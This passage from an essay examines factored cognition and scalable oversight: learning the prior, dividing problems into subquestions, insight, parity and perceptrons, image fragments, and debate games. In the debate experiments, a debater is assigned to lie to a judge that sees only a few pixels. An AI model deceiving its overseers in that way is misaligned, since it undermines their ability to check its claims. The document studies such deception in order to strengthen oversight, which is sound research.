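Christiano later proposed *learning the prior*, a way to get useful notes without asking anyone to learn from the data. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*.

In her example, people want to identify dog breeds but don't know them all. They have a set of labelled photographs, *D*, in which every husky is standing on snow, and a new, unlabelled set in which some huskies are on grass. A neural network trained on *D* might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit *D*, but the second fails on grass. People would find the first far more believable, and the method is designed to use that judgment.

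It searches for the notes *z* with the highest value of

$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)$$

where *H* stands for human judgment. *P_H*(*z*) is how plausible a person finds the notes before seeing any data. *P_H*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability she gives to the label *y* for the photograph *x* if she takes the notes as true. By Bayes' rule, the notes with the highest total are those she would consider most likely if she could learn from all of *D*.

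The procedure has four steps:

1. People judge which of two sets of notes is more plausible, and which labels are more likely given certain notes. Comparisons are easier than stating exact probabilities.
2. Developers train models to predict these judgments.
3. A search uses the models to find the notes with the highest total.
4. People use those notes to label a random sample of the new photographs, and a final model learns to label the rest as they would.

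Suppose *D* has 100 photographs of huskies, and both rules give each one a probability of 0.9 of being a husky. The natural logarithms of these probabilities sum to about −10.5 for either rule. If people give the description of a wolf-like dog a prior probability of one in 100 and the rule about white pixels one in 10,000, adding the logarithms of the priors brings the totals to −15.1 and −19.7, so the sensible description has the higher total.

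The data can still outweigh human judgment. If some of the dogs are half hidden while the snow is always visible, the rule about white pixels might give each photograph a probability of 0.95. Its total would rise to −14.3, and it would win. The prior counts once, but every photograph adds to the sum, so a bad rule with a small advantage per photograph will beat a good one if the set is large enough. Better notes might avoid this by stating that the huskies in *D* happen to be on snow, but the search would have to find those notes.

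This procedure suits workers with short memories because nobody has to consider more than one photograph at a time. The learning happens in the search, and a worker only reads the result. But Christiano acknowledged that a person with a few pages of notes would make worse predictions than one who had spent years practising on the same data. Barnes likewise thought that looking for features described in words might not work as well as unconscious pattern recognition, and suggested adding diagrams.

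The last step also leaves room for rare failures. Suppose people check 1,000 of the final model's answers before it gives 10,000 more. A model that makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 answers has about a 90% chance of passing the check, and will then make one such mistake on average.

### When the notes are too long to read

To match a large neural network, the notes might have to contain everything the network has learned. Christiano considered notes trillions of words long. Reading a trillion words at 250 a minute would take one person more than 30,000 years of full-time work. Christiano therefore proposed that another model could hold the notes and produce whichever part someone asked for, with amplification or debate to help people use them.

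*Notes on Learning the Prior* separates two jobs that become harder at this size. To label one photograph, a worker may need only the few pages about dogs that look like wolves, so splitting the notes could work reasonably well. But she must also judge how plausible the notes are as a whole, which is harder to split up because pages that seem sensible individually can contradict each other. A million pages form about 500 billion pairs, and some contradictions appear only when someone reads three or more pages together. If this judgment fails, the search can no longer separate sensible notes from notes that merely fit the data.

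Some knowledge may also be unsuitable for text of any length. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photographs from written notes. The notes would have to explain how to calculate edges from individual pixels and then combine the edges into ears and tails. She suggests that the notes could instead be a neural network with written labels on its parts, such as "detects dog ears" on one unit. The person could then use the network's ear and tail detectors without knowing how they work.

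But the labels could be wrong. A network that had learned to detect snow would fit *D* just as well if someone labelled its snow detector "husky". A person might catch the error by noticing that the supposed husky detector responds to snow and not to ears, tail or fur. Barnes thought it much less clear what kind of notes would work for a subject such as protein folding, where people have no natural ability to draw on.

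About a year after his original proposal, Christiano wrote that he had moved away from the idea of huge notes held by a separate model. He expected the notes would have to reflect the structure of the neural network itself. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked with him on debate, thought the notes would probably end up being the network's weights. The method would then depend on researchers' ability to explain what happens inside a network, so they would again have to interpret learned intuitions. Barnes said on a podcast that none of the versions they had in mind seemed likely to work, although she thought the direction was right.

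### Notes or weights

Designers of AI agents face a practical form of the same choice. They can have an agent save what it learns in a file and read the file before its next task, or they can train the agent on its experience, which changes its weights. Supervisors have good reason to prefer the file, because they can read it, correct one entry and see how the agent's behaviour changes. Weights can store patterns that nobody has put into words, but supervisors can't simply read the weights.

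To compare notes with training, developers could give two copies of a model the same thousand solved cases. One copy would write notes on the cases, and the developers would train the other on them. Both would then attempt new cases, including some from an unfamiliar setting, like the huskies on grass. If the trained copy did better, the difference would show how much the notes had left out. A better note-writer might have noticed more, though, so the result wouldn't prove that the missing part can't be written down.

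Success with notes would also be easy to misread, because the model may already have the skill that the notes describe. A language model can follow the note "use the chain rule" because it learned calculus during training. The same note would be useless to Yudkowsky's worker, who started the day knowing only arithmetic. Developers could test for this by giving the notes to a weaker model that lacks the skill. If it improved nearly as much as it would from training on the cases themselves, the notes would contain most of what could be learned from the cases. If only the stronger model could use the notes, the tree would still depend on workers who had already done years of learning.

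## How does anyone know which subquestion to ask?

Even workers with years of learning have to decide how to divide a problem. Someone comparing two transit designs can immediately split the question into usefulness, cost and risk, because people have compared transit designs before. A researcher with a new problem often has no such list. She may work for months before she sees what she should have asked, and by then she may have nearly finished. But in a decomposition tree, someone has to write each subquestion before anyone can start on it.

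### Subproblems and progress

Suppose a chess player has to choose a move. She could think about the position for an hour or ask a colleague whether moving her bishop to a certain square would be a mistake. She learns something either way, so it isn't obvious why only the colleague's task seems to be a subproblem.

One way to tell them apart is by the length of the answer, counting only what the player needs to make her choice. The colleague can reply, "Yes, it loses in four moves." After an hour of her own thinking, the player has half-formed plans and impressions of a dozen moves, which nobody could fit into a short message. People in Ought's relay experiment were trying to pass on this kind of progress when they spent their turns catching up on each other's notes.

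A good split lets each team do its part without knowing most of the details of the others' work. Three teams can each write 300,000 lines of a large program almost independently if a few pages describe how the parts connect. If every team has to understand the others' code, each line becomes harder to write.

The worker who chooses how to split a question has to guess how long each answer will be, because nobody knows until someone has found it. The answer to "Why do these two measurements disagree?" might be "a loose cable", or it might require a new theory.

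### Designing a house

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed the features that make a problem *well structured*:

- There is a definite test for a solution, which a machine could apply.
- The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
- She can also represent every move she might consider.
- Anything she might learn about the problem fits into the same representation.
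- If she has to act in the world, she can predict exactly what her actions will do.
- All of this takes a practicable amount of computation and searching.

Designing an original house has almost none of these features. The client describes the family's needs and sets a budget, which the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. Nobody can list the possible designs in advance, because the materials alone could include marble, synthetic rubber, camel hides and ice.

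Architects divide the work anyway. In Simon's account, they split the design of a house into a floor plan and a structure, then the structure into supports, roofing, outer covering and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring. The heating is then an ordinary calculation about how to keep the rooms at 70 degrees when it is five below zero outside. Simon called a design problem like this well structured in the small but ill structured in the large.

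Nobody has to know how to split the whole problem at the start, which is encouraging for factored cognition. Each part of the design reminds the architect of further requirements, which she finds in her memory, in handbooks or by asking specialists. Simon saw no reason to think AI systems would need a fundamentally new process to do the same. They would need a large memory and a way to notice when something in it had become relevant. Workers can also read one answer before deciding what to ask next, so a decomposition tree can grow as the work proceeds.

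Noticing which questions to ask is harder to divide among workers than calculating the answers. An architect with a drawing of the whole house may see that the upstairs bathroom will need a pipe through the dining room ceiling, but two workers who design those rooms separately have no reason to think of it. Simon warned that people who solve a problem in parts tend to neglect the links between them, and that a later decision may undo an earlier one whose reasons everyone has forgotten. The order of the questions also matters, because an architect who starts with the front of the house will design a different building from one who starts with the rooms.

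Large organisations deal with this by bringing the parts back together. Simon quoted Sir Oswyn Murray's account, from about fifty years earlier, of how the British navy designed a battleship. Separate departments, each with a fairly well-defined job, worked on the engines, guns, torpedoes and wireless. Near the end they generally found that their requirements overlapped and could not all be met. About fourteen departments helped settle the final details, resolving their conflicts at round-table conferences. The navy had built many ships and presumably knew how to divide the work, yet it still needed a meeting to discuss the whole design. A tree of subquestions would need a node that could read enough of the design to resolve such conflicts.

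A plan that nobody can revise makes this worse. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine (2017) studied 22 online workers in six teams that developed websites by following *workflows*, which divide a project into tasks in advance. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often kept them from changing the plan when they learned something new. These were case studies, so they can't show how much better a more flexible team would have done. Workers in a decomposition tree have more freedom, because they write their own subquestions. But if one of them discovers that the question three levels above her was the wrong one, she can report it only through her answer, and each person above her has to recognise that it matters and pass it on.

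### A board with two missing squares

Solving a problem with a clear goal and fixed rules can also depend on asking the right question. Simon pointed out that a problem may take an impractical amount of computation in its original representation and be easy in another. The philosopher Max Black published a good example in 1946. A chessboard missing two diagonally opposite corners has 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares?

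An obvious way to split the puzzle is to pick a square and ask whether the board can be covered if the domino on that square lies horizontally, then ask the same for a vertical domino. Each question splits again at the next empty square. Every subquestion is clear, and a worker can easily check that a domino fits. But the board can't be covered, so the workers have to rule out every possible arrangement.

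The colours of the squares give a much shorter solution. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so the damaged board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Neighbouring squares differ in colour, so each domino covers one square of each. Thirty-one dominoes would therefore cover 31 squares of each colour, which means they can't cover the damaged board.

A tree could handle this easily. "How many squares of each colour are left?" and "Which colours does a domino cover?" are good subquestions with very short answers. But the puzzle is only about shapes, so somebody has to think of asking about colour.

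Going without that idea can be extremely expensive. *Resolution*, a standard method in automated reasoning, works by combining two statements at a time. From "A or B" and "not A, or C", for instance, it derives "B or C". A worker who sees only those lines can check the step, so a resolution proof splits into pieces about as small as anyone could want. Dantchev and Riis (2001), in *Planar tautologies hard for resolution*, proved that on a board with 2*n* squares along each side, any resolution proof that the dominoes won't fit has a length of at least

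$$2^{\Omega(n)}$$

which means that it grows exponentially with *n*. Doubling the width of a large board roughly squares this lower bound. The computer scientist John McCarthy had conjectured this in 1964. The argument about colours takes the same few lines on a board of any even width.

This limit applies to resolution, and other methods may avoid it. *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (2019) notes that automated reasoning programs have trouble discovering the idea of colouring the board, but presents a different short argument, in another proof system, that is much easier for a computer to find. A tree that misses the human solution might therefore find another shortcut if its designers allow more powerful steps.

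### How people think of the colours

For *In Search of Insight* (1990), Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon studied people working on this puzzle. Some received a blank grid, and others received one with the words "bread" and "butter" on alternate squares. Those with the words tended to solve it faster, probably because the labels drew their attention to the pairs of squares that a domino covers.

Psychologists call this an *insight problem* because people often get stuck and then suddenly see the answer. *What makes an insight problem?* presents Kaplan and Simon's work as a rare attempt to explain how people solve such problems through ordinary search. They argued that people use rules of thumb to narrow the search. One useful rule is to look for what stays the same in every failed attempt. For example, someone who places 30 dominoes is always left with two squares of the same colour.

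A supervisor could easily write this rule into a worker's instructions, but the person who benefits from it has usually made several failed attempts herself. If a different worker makes each attempt, each worker sees only one pair of leftover squares and has nothing to compare it with. The tree could add a worker who reads reports of many failures, but she would spot the pattern only if the reports included the position or colour of the leftover squares, and the other workers might just write "two squares left over".

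Familiarity with the subject helps too. *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) found that chess players solved the puzzle more often than other people and had a weaker "Aha!" experience when they did. They were no better at a different insight problem, so their advantage seems to come from knowing chessboards rather than from a general talent for insight. Ramanujan's experience may have led him to continued fractions in a similar way.

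Finding a better representation of a problem isn't always enough to solve it. Batchelder and Alexander (2012), in *Insight Problem Solving*, emphasise that a solver can represent an insight problem in several ways, each with its own set of possibilities to search. In a matchstick puzzle named after the psychologist George Katona, 16 sticks form five squares, and the solver has to move three sticks to leave four squares of the same size. It helps to notice that 16 sticks are exactly enough for four squares with no shared sides, but the solver still has to work out which sticks to move. In *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem*, some of the 168 participants received hints. Hints about how to represent the puzzle or where to search did little on their own, but people who received both were more likely to solve it.

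### Getting warmer

A tree could save a lot of work if its workers could tell when they were getting close to a solution. Supervisors could ask for progress reports, give more time to the promising lines and drop the rest. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, tested whether people can tell when they are getting close.

Volunteers worked on problems and marked every 15 seconds how close they felt to the answer, on a line running from "cold" to "hot". Some were insight problems. In one, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake after 60 days, and the solver has to say when they covered half of it (day 59). The others were puzzles that people normally solve in steps or, in a second experiment, algebra problems from a school textbook.

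People felt gradually warmer during the minute before they solved an algebra problem, but on the insight problems their ratings hardly rose until they had the answer. This difference was only a tendency. Metcalfe and Wiebe measured it with a correlation that would be 1 if a person's ratings always rose more steeply on the ordinary problems and 0 if there were no difference. It averaged 0.26 among the 19 people with usable ratings in the first experiment and 0.35 among the 39 in the second.

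People were also poor at predicting which insight problems they would solve. Before starting, 48 students in the second experiment ranked the problems by how likely they thought they were to solve them, and estimated their chances. The researchers compared these rankings with a simple alternative, ranking the problems by how many of the students solved them.

| | Algebra problems | Insight problems |
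|---|---|---|
| Correlation between students' own rankings and their success | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Correlation between the group's success rate and a student's success | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Share of problems students expected to solve | 73% | 59% |
| Share they solved | 55% | 34% |

Other people's results were therefore a much better guide than a student's own feeling, especially on the insight problems. (The group's success rate included the student's own result, but that made up only about 2% of it.) Supervisors could record how often workers had solved similar questions and use that as a guide, but a new research problem may have no similar questions.

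The distinction between the two kinds of problem is less secure than the table suggests. Metcalfe and Wiebe took most of their insight problems from earlier writers and admitted that their criterion was not well defined. They suggested using the warmth ratings to define insight in future, but then insight would come without warning by definition, and this would no longer be a discovery.

A later experiment also failed to find the pattern. *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016) showed 51 people short videos of magic tricks and asked them to work out how the tricks were done. Participants rated their progress at regular intervals and said whether each solution had come by insight. The warmth ratings did not differ between insight and other solutions. But the solutions people attributed to insight were more often correct, and people were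 more confident in them. So a sudden feeling of having the answer may be worth reporting, even if the worker had no earlier sign that it was coming.

### What it costs to try every question

A defender of factored cognition can reply that the tree doesn't need insight, because its unlimited workers can try every question, and one of them will eventually ask about the colours of the squares.

Suppose that solving a problem takes six steps and there are ten plausible questions to ask at each. The number of possible paths is

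$$10^6 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

If it takes a worker 15 minutes to explore each path, exploring them all takes 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. An expert who can't identify the best question may still be able to narrow the choice to two. If the right one is always among them, only

$$2^6 = 64$$

paths remain, and a worker can explore them in 16 hours. The expert doesn't have to solve anything to make this difference. She only needs a rough sense of direction.

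That sense has to be reliable, though. If the right question is among her top two 90% of the time at each step, her chance of keeping the right path through all six steps is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Someone who chose two questions at random each time would keep it only 64 times in a million. Keeping three questions instead of two makes her less likely to lose the right path, but it raises the number of paths from 64 to 729.

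The calculation also assumes that the right question is one of the ten. In the chessboard puzzle, a worker who lists the possible positions of the next domino can explore every path on her list without considering colour. Adding workers doesn't help unless some of them look for different ways to represent the problem, and nobody knows how long a complete list of representations would be.

Trying more paths also requires a more accurate judge. Suppose a supervisor can recognise the right answer but mistakenly accepts one wrong answer in a thousand. If she reviews 64 paths, she'll probably accept no wrong answers, but if she reviews a million, she'll accept about a thousand, all of which will look as good to her as the right one.

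This is less of a problem in mathematics, where developers can let a system try a huge number of unpromising splits and use a proof-checking program to keep only the proofs that work. The successful attempts also show which questions helped, and a model trained on them may acquire some of the expert's sense of what to ask. A good split for one type of problem may also work for many others. The argument about colours, once someone has found it, works for any two missing squares of the same colour.

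But the proof checker doesn't test whether the theorem was worth proving or whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician wanted to know. Outside mathematics, if supervisors use a tree to find out why a city's buses are losing passengers, it may return hundreds of explanations that each fit the available figures. Testing one of them could mean changing the timetable and waiting a year, so the supervisors can test only a few, and someone with a sense of which are promising will have to choose.

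## Can a pattern be recognised from fragments?

Someone who sees a friend in a photograph recognises him at once, without having to work out which question to ask. Supervisors could divide this work by cutting the photograph into small pieces and giving one to each worker. This would work well for some pictures, such as one of a zebra. A zebra has stripes all over its body, so a small piece is a good clue, and several pieces together are a better one. But a pattern can also exist only in how the pieces combine, so that no single piece gives any clue to it.

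### A pattern that no fragment contains

The simplest pattern of this kind is *parity*. Suppose each of *k* lights is on or off at random with equal probability. Their parity is whether an even number of them are on.

Suppose a worker must say whether the number of lit lights in a group of ten is even or odd, but she can see only nine of them. If she counts six that are on, the total is even if the last light is off and odd if it is on. She knows nothing about the last light, so she can only say that the chance of an even total is 50%. The same is true whichever nine lights she sees. With *k* lights, any *k* − 1 of them give no information about whether the total is even or odd.

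Yet the task is very easy to divide. The first worker looks at the first light and passes on the message "odd" if it is on or "even" if it is off. Each worker after her looks at one more light and changes the message if that light is on. If *b* is 1 for a light that is on and 0 for one that is off, and *s* is 1 for "odd" and 0 for "even", the rule for the *i*th worker is

$$s_i = s_{i-1} + b_i \pmod 2$$

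where "mod 2" means that 1 + 1 counts as 0. For the lights on, off, on, on, the messages are odd, odd, even, odd. Nobody handles more than two bits, and everyone can understand her step, because the message always states whether the number so far is odd or even.

A pattern that is invisible in every fragment may therefore still be easy to put together, provided the workers know the rule. If they had only a set of rows labelled "yes" or "no", they would not find the rule by studying the lights one at a time, or even nine at a time.

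### Following a line

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, studied an early kind of pattern-recognising machine called a *perceptron*. Many detectors each examine part of a picture, and the machine multiplies each detector's output by a fixed weight and adds the results. It outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. The same kind of weighted sum often predicted grades and parole violations better than experts did.

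Some properties of a shape, such as convexity, suit this method. A figure is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A machine can test this by checking points in threes, to see whether any point between two points of the figure is missing from it. Each check is independent of the others, and the figure is convex if it passes them all.

Minsky and Papert proved that no perceptron can decide whether a figure is *connected*, meaning all in one piece, if each detector sees only a small window of fixed size. Their proof needs only four figures. Each can consist of three long horizontal lines and a short stroke at each end that joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom one.

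| Left stroke joins the middle line to | Right stroke joins the middle line to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Top | Bottom line is loose |
| Bottom | Top | Connected |
| Top | Bottom | Connected |
| Bottom | Bottom | Top line is loose |

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the figure with both strokes at the top scores −1. Moving either stroke alone to the bottom makes the figure connected, so it must raise the score by more than 1. The lines are so long that no detector covers both ends, so the two increases add up when both strokes move. The last figure in the table therefore scores more than +1, and the machine wrongly classifies it as connected.

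The figure is connected exactly when the two strokes differ, so this is a parity problem with two lights. One worker could look at the left end, another at the right, and a third could compare their answers. Small windows are a problem here only because the perceptron has to combine them by voting.

With a more tangled figure, workers could follow the line from one window to the next. A later chapter of *Perceptrons* describes a machine that moves around a figure and determines whether it is connected while storing only two positions. A perceptron that does this on a 100-by-100 grid needs detectors that each cover many hundreds of points. Minsky and Papert noted that a step-by-step process can use what it has found to choose where to look next, while a perceptron has to run every detector, including the irrelevant ones. A decomposition tree can also work step by step, but a fixed rubric whose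 scores a program adds up can't.

### Photographs as bags of patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how well a neural network could recognise objects in photographs without information about how their parts fit together to form a shape. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that researchers use to compare image recognition systems. Their network, BagNet, scored small square patches of a photograph for every category, such as "flamingo" or "typewriter", then averaged the scores without using the patches' positions.

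The photographs were 224 pixels wide. With patches 33 pixels wide, each covering about 2% of the picture, BagNet's five best guesses included the correct category 87.6% of the time. With patches 17 pixels wide, each covering about 0.6%, the figure was 80.5%. VGG-16, a well-known network that could use the whole picture, reached 90.1%. So local clues, added together, provided most of what a network needed for this test.

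Splitting the picture also made BagNet's mistakes easier to understand, because the researchers could see how much each patch had contributed. BagNet often identified the tench, a large fish, from human fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for photographs. It mistook a cleaver for an apple because of the green edges of sliced cucumber in the picture. A picture of five separate wheels would give it more evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle would.

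People recognise objects differently from the neural network VGG-16. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled the layout of pictures but kept their textures, VGG-16 still scored 79.4%, while people found the pictures much harder to recognise. More accurate networks of the time relied more than VGG-16 on relations between distant parts of a picture. The result is therefore better evidence of what the ImageNet test required than of how vision works in general. Answering a question such as "Is the dog on the lead the man is holding?" would require relating distant parts of the picture.

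BagNet does not show that a low-bandwidth overseer could recognise a photograph. A 33-by-33-pixel patch contains 1,089 pixels, while such an overseer sees about six. BagNet also relied on a large trained network to score each patch, much as Einhorn's formula relied on doctors to code each biopsy.

### When a tiny cut makes a picture unrecognisable

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, found that people's accuracy can fall very suddenly as patches of a picture get smaller. Supervisors might expect a gradual decline if their workers can do well with patches. The researchers recruited participants through a crowdsourcing website and asked them to identify pieces of pictures. According to Weizmann USA's *Advancing Technology*, they cut some pictures down step by step and gradually lowered the resolution of others.

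Ullman's *Minimal Images Class* describes tests with over 15,000 people to find *minimal images*, which people can recognise but which become unrecognisable after any of five small reductions. In one example, 93% of people recognised the minimal image and 3% recognised a slightly reduced version. In others, recognition fell from 88% to 14% and from 79% to zero.

The features in a minimal image depend on each other, and people can't interpret the image if one is missing. A complete picture is much less fragile because it contains many minimal images. Ullman reports an average of about 17 for each class of object, so only one worker in a tree of workers would need to receive a usable piece.

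A context limit that is slightly too small could make a task impossible for workers who would have managed it easily with a little more of the picture. Overlapping pieces would help, because a feature that one piece cuts in half may be intact in the next. Supervisors could find the smallest workable size by testing people with pieces of different sizes, but it would probably differ between pictures.

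### Faces

Seeing more of a picture can also make a part of it harder to judge. In 1987 the psychologists Andrew Young, Deborah Hellawell and Dennis Hay joined the top half of one famous face to the bottom half of another. People were slower to name the person in the top half when the halves lined up than when one was shifted sideways. The aligned halves look like a new person's face, and the bottom half is hard to ignore. Turning the picture upside down removed this *composite-face effect*.

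A worker who saw only the top half would avoid the confusion, so limited context would help her with this question. But the effect also suggests that people normally recognise a face partly from how its features fit together. Workers who each saw only an eye or a mouth would lose that information unless they reported more than a description of the feature, such as its exact position, so that someone else could calculate the distances.

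### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes say that a mammogram looks bad before they have found anything wrong with it. In *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016) showed radiologists mammograms for half a second each and asked them to rate how abnormal each one seemed. They measured performance with *d′*, which is 0 if the ratings don't separate normal from abnormal cases at all. The radiologists' *d′* was about 1, which means that someone shown one normal and one abnormal mammogram would pick the abnormal one about 76% of the time.

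The same radiologists did no better than chance when asked to mark where the abnormality was. This looks like a clear case of holistic judgment, since they knew something about the whole image without knowing which part was responsible.

In another experiment, however, Evans and colleagues cut the mammograms into patches that each showed about an eighth of a breast. Radiologists could tell patches from women with cancer from patches from healthy women even when the patch contained no tumour, and even when it came from the other breast. The signal was weak, with a *d′* between 0.33 and 0.40. But if *n* patches give independent clues of equal strength, combining them gives

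$$d'_{\text{whole}} = \sqrt{n}\; d'_{\text{patch}}$$

With eight patches, the total is between 0.93 and 1.13, about what the radiologists achieved with whole images. The patches are probably not fully independent, so the real total would be lower. Even so, an impression that seems to come from the whole mammogram may be a sum of faint local clues. The researchers call the signal "global" because it is spread throughout the tissue. Parity is global in a different sense, because no part of the row gives any information about the parity of the whole.

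How supervisors divided a mammogram would still matter. When Evans and colleagues removed the fine detail from the images, *d′* fell from 1.06 to 0.26. Workers who each saw a small area in full detail could therefore be useful, but a worker who saw a blurred view of the whole breast would miss most of the signal.

A single radiologist's first impression is also unreliable. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (2023), 39 radiologists rated the same mammograms twice. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency and 0.75 counts as good, none reached 0.75. Agreement between radiologists was only 0.31. If their errors are unrelated, averaging eight radiologists' ratings would raise this to about 0.78.

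Extra time may not strengthen the impression much. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, found no consistent difference between half a second and unlimited viewing. A computer may be able to imitate the impression. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* (2023) reports that measurements of an image's overall characteristics can predict how radiologists will react to it. Such measurements would give supervisors something to calculate and check, even if no radiologist could have told them what to measure.

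### Arguing about a single pixel

Debate is another way to use fragments. Two debaters who can see the whole picture argue about which piece matters, instead of every piece going to a worker. Christiano tried this in a game with a judge who couldn't see the picture. One debater might say the picture shows a cat because the animal has pointed ears. If the other disagrees, the first makes a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. They continue until they disagree about one pixel, and the judge looks at it.

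After three rounds, Christiano believed an honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as fairly strong evidence that amplification could also classify images. He reasoned that a tree of workers could follow the same claims in reverse, from pixels to lines to ears to a cat.

Irving and colleagues built a website for a similar game, in which each debater may reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says the picture shows a cat and points out its green eye. Bob, who has to lie, says it shows a dog in a field and the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the spot, and draws a thin rectangle to show where. Bob then has to invent something else that fits the surrounding pixels. Alice can also state a pixel's colour without revealing it. If she were lying, Bob could win by revealing that pixel, so his silence counts as agreement.

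The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie successfully, but they had played only informally. Cats and dogs are also an easy case, because people can describe how they differ. One critic suggested using photographs of two people who look alike. Their friends can reliably tell them apart without being able to explain how, so an honest debater might recognise the right person but be unable to name a distinguishing feature. Although the judge could check any pixel, nobody could tell her which one would settle the question.

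### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

For a more formal test, Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits and replaced the people with programs. The judge was a small neural network trained to guess a digit from four or six randomly chosen pixels of its strokes. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, and the judge then chose the digit it rated more likely. To make the test harder, the researchers counted a picture as a success only if the honest debater won against all nine wrong digits.

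| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, if the liar doesn't commit to a digit | Debate, if both commit to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Debate helped most when both players had to name a digit at the start. Otherwise, the judge considered all ten digits and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one, so the liar could adapt its claim to the pixels already revealed. A supervisor checking a claim from a few fragments should therefore have both sides state their claims first.

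Many of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. The judge often accepted a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit. A 4 may differ from a 9 mainly in the gap at the top, and the honest debater could not show the judge that gap.

The judge saw only six pixels but also knew where each one was, so it had more information than a low-bandwidth overseer would. There are about 3 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose six positions in a 28 by 28 pixel picture, far more than the 10⁸ inputs that Christiano felt safe with. The judge also considered all six pixels together, and both debaters could see the entire picture. The experiment therefore tested whether a judge can check a claim with a few well-chosen fragments. It leaves open whether workers who had only fragments could have recognised the digit.

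It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the argument itself. A later version of the experiment used digits, clothes and small colour photographs, and revealed four of each picture's 36 squares. When the researchers trained the judge only on random squares, debaters' answers were correct 5 to 23 percentage points more often than those of a single adviser who chose all four squares. But debate was never more than about three points better than averaging the judge's verdicts over many random sets of squares. When the researchers trained the judge on the squares that debaters or advisers chose, debate had no meaningful advantage over a single adviser.

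Averaging works for these pictures because a few random squares usually contain some information about the answer. In the row of lights, everyone who missed a light would have to report a 50% chance, so their average would also be 50%.

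## Can a book, a codebase or a plan be judged from its parts?

A few random pages of a detective novel may not help a reader judge whether the solution makes sense, whereas a few random squares of a photograph usually give some clue to what it shows. The consistency of a plot, the quality of a program's design and a plan's chance of working are all global properties, but some global properties are much easier than others to assess piece by piece.

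### Counting, comparing and taking in the whole

Suppose a hospital has a 200-page plan for moving to a new building. No single page gives the total cost, but workers can each price one page, and another can add up the prices. Workers could count a character's appearances in a novel, or the untested functions in a program, the same way. Graders rely on this kind of addition when they use a rubric that gives an essay points for separate qualities.

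If the surgeons and the pharmacists both plan to use the only large lift on Monday morning, judging each department's page separately and adding up the results won't reveal the conflict, because each page makes sense by itself. Someone has to compare the pages. A novel has a similar fault if a character loses an arm in chapter 2 and plays the violin in chapter 30, and so does a program if one file sends a distance in metres and another expects feet.

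Other judgments seem to be reactions to the whole. A reader may feel that a novel drags in the middle, or an experienced manager may feel that the parts of the hospital's plan don't fit together, even though she can't find a conflict between them. She may be responding to many small comparisons she can't list, much as a radiologist's first impression of a mammogram may come from faint local clues.

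### The cost of comparing everything

A tree of workers could look for contradictions in a 500-page novel by giving each worker two pages to compare. The number of pairs is

$$\frac{500 \times 499}{2} = 124{,}750$$

If each page has 250 words and people read 250 words a minute, a pair of pages takes two minutes to read and all the pairs take about 4,200 hours, or two years of full-time work. One person can read the novel in a little over eight hours.

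Comparing pairs would also miss some contradictions. Suppose a ferry is the only way to reach an island, it doesn't run on Sundays, and the heroine arrives on a Sunday. Any two of these facts are compatible, so finding the contradiction could require comparing three pages at once. The novel has about 20.7 million groups of three pages, which would take about 500 years to read.

An index would take much less work. Workers could go through the novel once and list every fact under a heading, such as "ferry" or a character's name, and other workers could then check each list. Someone checking the "ferry" list would notice the problem if all three facts were there. But the page on which the heroine arrives may not mention a ferry, and church bells may be the only sign that it is Sunday, so the worker who indexes that page would have no reason to put it under "ferry".

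### Why summaries lose the detail that matters

Workers could also summarise each chapter and pass the summaries to someone who checks the whole plot. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) asked language models to shorten 200 fairy tales to about 1,000 words each. In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he chases the prince. One model's summary left out the brothers, so the dragon was supposed to be asleep when he chased the prince.

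The researchers then used another language model to look for contradictions. It reported them in 31% of the original tales and in at least 45% of each model's summaries. Many of these reports were probably false alarms, so the difference is more informative than either figure.

The model that left out the dragon's brothers was given the whole tale. A worker who summarises one chapter is in a worse position, because a chapter she hasn't seen may determine which details matter. Detective novelists deliberately make important clues look trivial. If the butler's wet shoes in chapter 3 later reveal the murderer, a worker could have kept them only by keeping every similar detail, which would make her summary almost as long as the chapter.

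Supervisors can avoid this if they know what to ask before the worker starts reading. The question "Whose shoes were wet?" has a short answer. But nobody knows in advance which details to ask about when checking whether the plot contradicts itself anywhere. The summaries could include pointers to the original pages, as in Ought's system, although a later worker would still need a reason to open one. For some tasks, mathematicians can prove the minimum amount of information the workers must exchange, which limits how short their messages can be.

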